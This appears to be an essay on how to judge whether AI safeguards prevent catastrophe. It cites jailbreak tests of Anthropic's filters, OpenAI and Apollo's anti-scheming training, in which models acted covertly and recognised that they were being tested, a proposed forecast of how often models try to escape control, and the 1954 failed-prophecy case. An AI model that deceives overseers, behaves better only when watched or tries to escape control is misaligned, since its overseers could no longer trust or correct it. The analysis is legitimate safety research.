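The most direct evidence of a safeguard's effect comes from testing the same model with and without it, a comparison no company could make by waiting to see whether an attack occurred. In early 2025 Anthropic tried about 10,000 machine-written prompts designed to trick one of its Claude models into giving forbidden information, mainly about chemical weapons. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without filters on the model's inputs and outputs, and 4.4% of the time with them.

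A sceptic can reply that Anthropic supplied the attackers. The test shows that the filters blocked forbidden answers, but not that anyone would have asked for them in earnest or could have used them to build a weapon. In the randomised laboratory trial of novices, access to mid-2025 models made no clear difference.

A further weakness of tests for whether a model deceives its developers is that the model may behave better when it recognises a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI, trained a model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, but some of the improvement came from the model recognising more often that it was being tested. A sceptic could add that the original 13% came from situations designed to provoke deception. If a model were dangerous enough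 to cause a catastrophe, nobody could safely remove its safeguards outside a laboratory to see what happened.

Published near misses are real events, the best-known being the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, after which outside investigators reported on how the AI agents had behaved. A near miss is stronger evidence of danger the closer it came to something worse. Ten near misses carry a total risk of 18% if each has a 2% chance of becoming a catastrophe, but only 0.1% if each has a 0.01% chance. A sceptic can accept every fact in the investigators' reports and still argue for the lower figure. To answer that argument, investigators would have to state what stopped each incident and whether it would also have stopped a more capable system. Publication also has to be compulsory, or the companies that report honestly will look more dangerous than those that keep quiet.

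Comparing developers can show what happens when one takes fewer precautions. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, used it to make large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Chatbots from other leading developers had stricter limits on such images, and none of them caused a scandal on that scale. This suggests the stricter limits had been preventing harm, though few users of those chatbots would have noticed.

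Grok could also post its pictures directly on X, Musk's social network, so the difference may be partly due to where people used it. A sceptic could add that everyone already knew image generators could make such pictures, and that the scandal has little bearing on whether an AI might escape human control. It may not be possible to compare developers on that danger for long, because a catastrophe caused by the least careful one would affect everyone else too.

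Companies can also state in advance what would make them tighten or relax their safeguards, as Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to do before vaccination campaigns. Anthropic's published policy required stronger protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical knowledge make weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had this ability, though it had not established that it did. The company said it might relax the protections if further tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold.

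Because Anthropic had published the threshold before releasing the model, outsiders could compare its decision with its policy. But a sceptic can object that the company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results, and that failing to rule out a danger is weak evidence that it exists. Some policies also set conditions that could be met without providing any evidence about the danger. OpenAI's policy, revised in April 2025, allows the company to loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI did so, it would be responding to competition, and the change would not show whether the safeguards were necessary.

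### When prophets say they prevented the disaster

The obvious objection to crediting advocates is that every failed prophet can claim that a warning prevented the disaster. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, made a similar excuse in 1954, though she credited her group's goodness rather than her warning. She had told her followers that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue them first. When neither came, she said she had received a new message from space that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood.

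Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, psychologists who had joined the group undercover, described these events in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). They reported that the most committed believers had avoided publicity before the deadline, but after the prophecy failed they kept their faith and tried hard to win converts. They attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. People who had given up jobs and possessions could reduce the discomfort by persuading others that they had been right. Critics of doomsday movements have cited the book ever since.

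Festinger's papers became available to researchers in early 2025, according to Bunk, a website on American history. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used them to argue that the book's main claims are false. The group had been recruiting for months before the deadline. Its members sent announcements to magazines, planned a book and tried to convert local teenagers. The group broke up soon after the deadline, and in 24 later books of Martin's teachings, Kelly found no mention of the flood or the message that cancelled it.

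The psychologists had also influenced the group they were studying. Its members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. When he came back and declared that his doubts had gone, Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. So a researcher who expected believers to find an excuse like this helped produce the best-known example of a prophet claiming to have prevented a disaster.

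Kelly overstates parts of his case. He writes that Martin "recanted", but his evidence is that she told a UFO magazine she had never really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. That sounds more like reinterpreting a failed prophecy than admitting an error. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's belief in UFOs deepened after the failure, and doubts that the book's flaws do much damage to the theory of cognitive dissonance. In a forum discussion of *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a commenter observes that Kelly shows the psychologists interfered more than they admitted, but not that they knew their conclusions were false.

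Even so, the book is now poor evidence that believers become more fervent when a prophecy fails. Kelly also cites studies of other religious groups that mostly found the opposite. In one, a Baha'i group that had wrongly predicted an apocalypse lost members, conviction and enthusiasm. Critics therefore can't assume that AI safety advocates would respond to a failed forecast by promoting their views more fervently.

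Martin's excuse was weak however her followers behaved, because she had not said before the deadline that spreading light could stop the flood, nobody could measure the light, and no observation could have proved her wrong. An advocate who first claims after a quiet decade that safety work prevented a catastrophe is in much the same position, even if he is right.

### What an advocate would have to say beforehand

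He would first have to define the catastrophe. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists what would count: catastrophic misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear harm; AI that disempowers people or harms them on a massive scale; and a small group of people taking control of a democratic country. Some of these need a threshold, such as a number of deaths, or people will argue afterwards about whether a serious cyberattack qualified.

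The advocate would also have to give the probability of catastrophe with and without particular precautions, and say what would count as having taken them. Greenblatt's 7% depends on political will and "significant investment", which people could judge very differently. Yudkowsky's forecast has the same problem. As quoted in *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, it applies to AI built "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". If superhuman AI arrives and everyone survives, he could say that circumstances had changed enough that the forecast no longer applied, unless he states now which changes would count.

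Finally, he would need to predict something that people could observe without a catastrophe. He might predict, for example, that by the end of 2028 outside testers will find that leading models try to escape human control in at least 20% of realistic tests without safeguards, and in fewer than 1% with them. He would add that if the rate without safeguards is also below 1%, models of that kind were much less dangerous than he had claimed, and governments should drop the rules that require those safeguards. A sceptic would expect a rate below 1% in both cases, so the result would favour one view over the other.

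This would test only one step towards a catastrophe. A sceptic could accept that models try to escape and still deny that they could succeed, so the advocate would need a separate forecast of whether they could. The sceptic should also say which incident would change his mind. If he would attribute any near miss to careless testing and any quiet decade to the absence of danger, his view is as untestable as Martin's.
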